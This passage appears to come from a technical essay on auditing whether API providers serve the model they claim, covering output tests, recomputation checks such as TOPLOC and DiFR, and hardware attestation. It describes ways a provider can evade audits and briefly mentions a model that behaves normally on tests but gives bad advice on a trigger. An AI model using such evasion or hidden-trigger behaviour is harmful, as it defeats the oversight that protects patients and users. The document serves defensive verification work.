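If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 64 and the overall p-value is about 0.005, so a difference that appears on only one of the five prompts can still be detected.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one in turn for each of the others. Each audit used 250 requests and a stored reference of 5,000 answers. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents. The test also works for closed models, because the reference answers can come from the developer's own API, but the tester then has to trust that API.

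The test also reacts to changes in settings. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added instructions, such as a required answer format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits. They tested substitution between different models, not quantised copies of one model, so their results don't show whether the audit would detect Provider B's copy.

### Comparing longer answers

Counting identical answers works for a choice of three colours, but two paragraphs of free text are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured similarity instead, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Their statistic is

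average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If answers from the same source agree in 12 positions on average and answers from different sources agree in 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It should be close to zero when the sources are the same. To judge whether 6 is unusually large, the software can shuffle the two samples together many times and recompute the statistic each time.

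With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and watermarked ones, which leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11 of the endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs, which could be because of quantisation, a wrongly implemented setting or a different model.

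A later evaluation, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the same test had a power below 20% against quantised copies of smaller models, even when every answer came from the copy. Because this is worse than the earlier result, an auditor should measure the test's power on its own model. In the same paper, text classifiers trained to distinguish original models from their 8-bit copies were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When asked directly, models gave reliable answers about their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could often make them claim another name.

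Differences between models from different developers are easier to find. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial API providers, and the test flagged one provider's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model.

The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The tester generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with its own copy of the model, scores these and the endpoint's answer by how highly the copy ranks their tokens, and finds where the endpoint's answer falls in the order. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so the positions should be spread evenly over many prompts. The tester can use ordinary questions, which makes the test harder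 for a provider to recognise. But according to *DiFR*, Zhu and colleagues found that the test couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from unquantised ones.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers choose different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words, so a test that expects one exact output distribution may flag them all. *API-TAIL*, from October 2026, therefore tests whether any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations could have produced the answers. It also tests for partial substitution, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

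The test gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

For each token, sₜ is its surprisal under the claimed model, Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that position, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. A different temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the tester first finds the temperature that brings their average closest to zero. A substitute model's answers may still have unusually high scores, so the tester counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with the highest that honest configurations normally produce, such as 7 out of 200.

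The researchers tested this on 26 ordinary endpoints that appeared honest, run by many providers. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each endpoint. The table shows the statistical power when a substitute wrote 10% of 200 answers.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Its previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
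| Qwen3.8-27B | Its previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a related model | 89% | 100% |

When the researchers calibrated the two older tests to accept the same range of honest configurations, neither test ever detected the previous Qwen release or the related Gemma model from short answers. With long answers, the new test always missed one deployment of the previous Qwen release, though it usually detected another.

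The list of legitimate configurations determines what the test treats as the same model. It includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so Provider B's copy would probably pass, as the researchers intended. An endpoint that added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although nothing suggested that its weights were wrong.

### Recomputing the provider's work

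Besides comparing samples, a verifier with the weights can run the prompt and the provider's answer through the model in a single pass and check whether the numbers agree. This is faster than generating the answer one token at a time. The check needs a tolerance because honest servers round differently.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), the provider keeps a record of activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the values and compares them with the record. In the main test, it compares the values' exponents, which give their rough size, and rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 differ.

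| What changed | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs, or the attention software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The threshold separated every case in these tests. Slight fine-tuning is harder to detect, and the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit computation was small. Ong and colleagues also describe how a provider can cheat by writing the answer with a small model, then running the large model once over the finished text to produce a valid record.

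*DiFR* addresses this problem by checking how the provider chose each token. Many inference engines add random noise to each candidate token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the provider reveals its sampling method and seed, the verifier can reproduce the noise. Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.4 for "tomorrow" and 2.3 for "today", but the provider's answer contains "today". Rounding could explain the gap of 0.1. The gap is zero when the provider's token is also the verifier's top choice, as it was for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is too large.

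This method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and it detects 8-bit copies within a few thousand. It was less reliable for small changes when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. With different GPUs, the standard version couldn't detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one model. A second method in the paper compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy, but it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

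At a temperature of 0 there is no noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed or any help from the provider. In November 2025 the researchers checked five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B this way, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit one, which matches the precision each company advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference.

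This suits Triage-1 well, because the auditor approved it at a temperature of 0. The hospital could give the auditor a sample of Provider B's real answers, with the patients' messages and the system prompt. At about 200 tokens per answer, 25 answers would provide about 5,000 tokens, which is probably enough to tell an 8-bit copy from the approved 16-bit weights. The hospital would need permission to share the messages or would have to run the check itself.

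### Behavioural evidence and attestation compared

| Check | What the provider must do | What the checker needs | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's label | Return a label and define it | Earlier labels | The provider reports the same configuration |
| Output test | Answer requests | Reference answers | Any difference was too small for the test to detect |
| Recomputation at temperature 0 | Honour the temperature setting | The weights and the full prompt | The answers fit the declared weights and precision |
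| Recomputation at other temperatures | Reveal seeds and the sampling method, or keep activation records | The weights and the full prompt | The same; activation records alone don't check sampling |
| Attestation | Run measured software in a TEE | Reference values and a verifier | Trusted software loaded files with the approved digests |

Output tests are cheap. An *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Attestation costs the provider much more to set up because it needs suitable hardware, engineering work and key management. Once running, it can identify the loaded files without sampling the model's outputs, if the TEE and the measured software are sound.

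The largest difference appears when a provider wants to cheat. A provider that recognises a test can send those requests to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one, and five fixed prompts asking for random choices are easy to recognise. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using a public set of prompts that anyone can use to repeat the test and a private set that changes over time. If the private results change while the public ones stay the same, the provider may have adapted to the public set. They also recommend spreading requests across different accounts, locations and network addresses.

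A provider may not need to recognise a test to evade it. Cross-entropy, a simple statistic, measures how likely the answers are under the reference model. *DiFR* describes adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its average cross-entropy matched the original's. A detector based on that average then did little better than chance, but the seed-based check still detected the copy.

Recomputation is harder to evade when the provider has to commit to a seed or an activation record for every answer, because it can't know which answers the verifier will check. If a provider substitutes 10% of its answers and the verifier can recognise each substitute, checking 44 random answers has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. Temperature-0 checks give weaker protection if customers normally use other temperatures, because the provider can serve only the temperature-0 requests honestly.

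Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulatory decisions, where a provider may have a reason to hide a change, and behavioural tests for monitoring and reproducible research. That division seems right for output tests. Recomputation falls between the two because it can catch a dishonest provider but can't check a closed model without its developer's help.

### Using behavioural tests with an attested digest

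Behavioural tests can find problems that a digest can't. For example, if Provider A's engine rounded the approved weights after loading and the manifest had no reference value for precision, recomputing a few thousand tokens would probably reveal the change. *DiFR* cites a software bug that a digest of the weights also would not have revealed, which stopped Anthropic's inference service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

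Attestation can also make behavioural tests more reliable by providing trustworthy reference answers. The auditor could generate these answers from the files it approved and sign them together with the files' digests. If Triage-1 were closed, an attested server could produce the answers, and the hospital could compare other hosts with that server instead of trusting an unattested API.

When the two kinds of evidence disagree, the disagreement helps the hospital find the cause. If the digests match but the answers have changed, engineers should check the prompt, the settings and the engine, and then consider whether someone has compromised the TEE. If the digests differ but the answers pass the tests, the provider may only have repackaged the files. The hospital should still wait for the auditor to approve the new digests, because a model could answer every test prompt normally and give bad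 advice only to patients who mention a particular drug.
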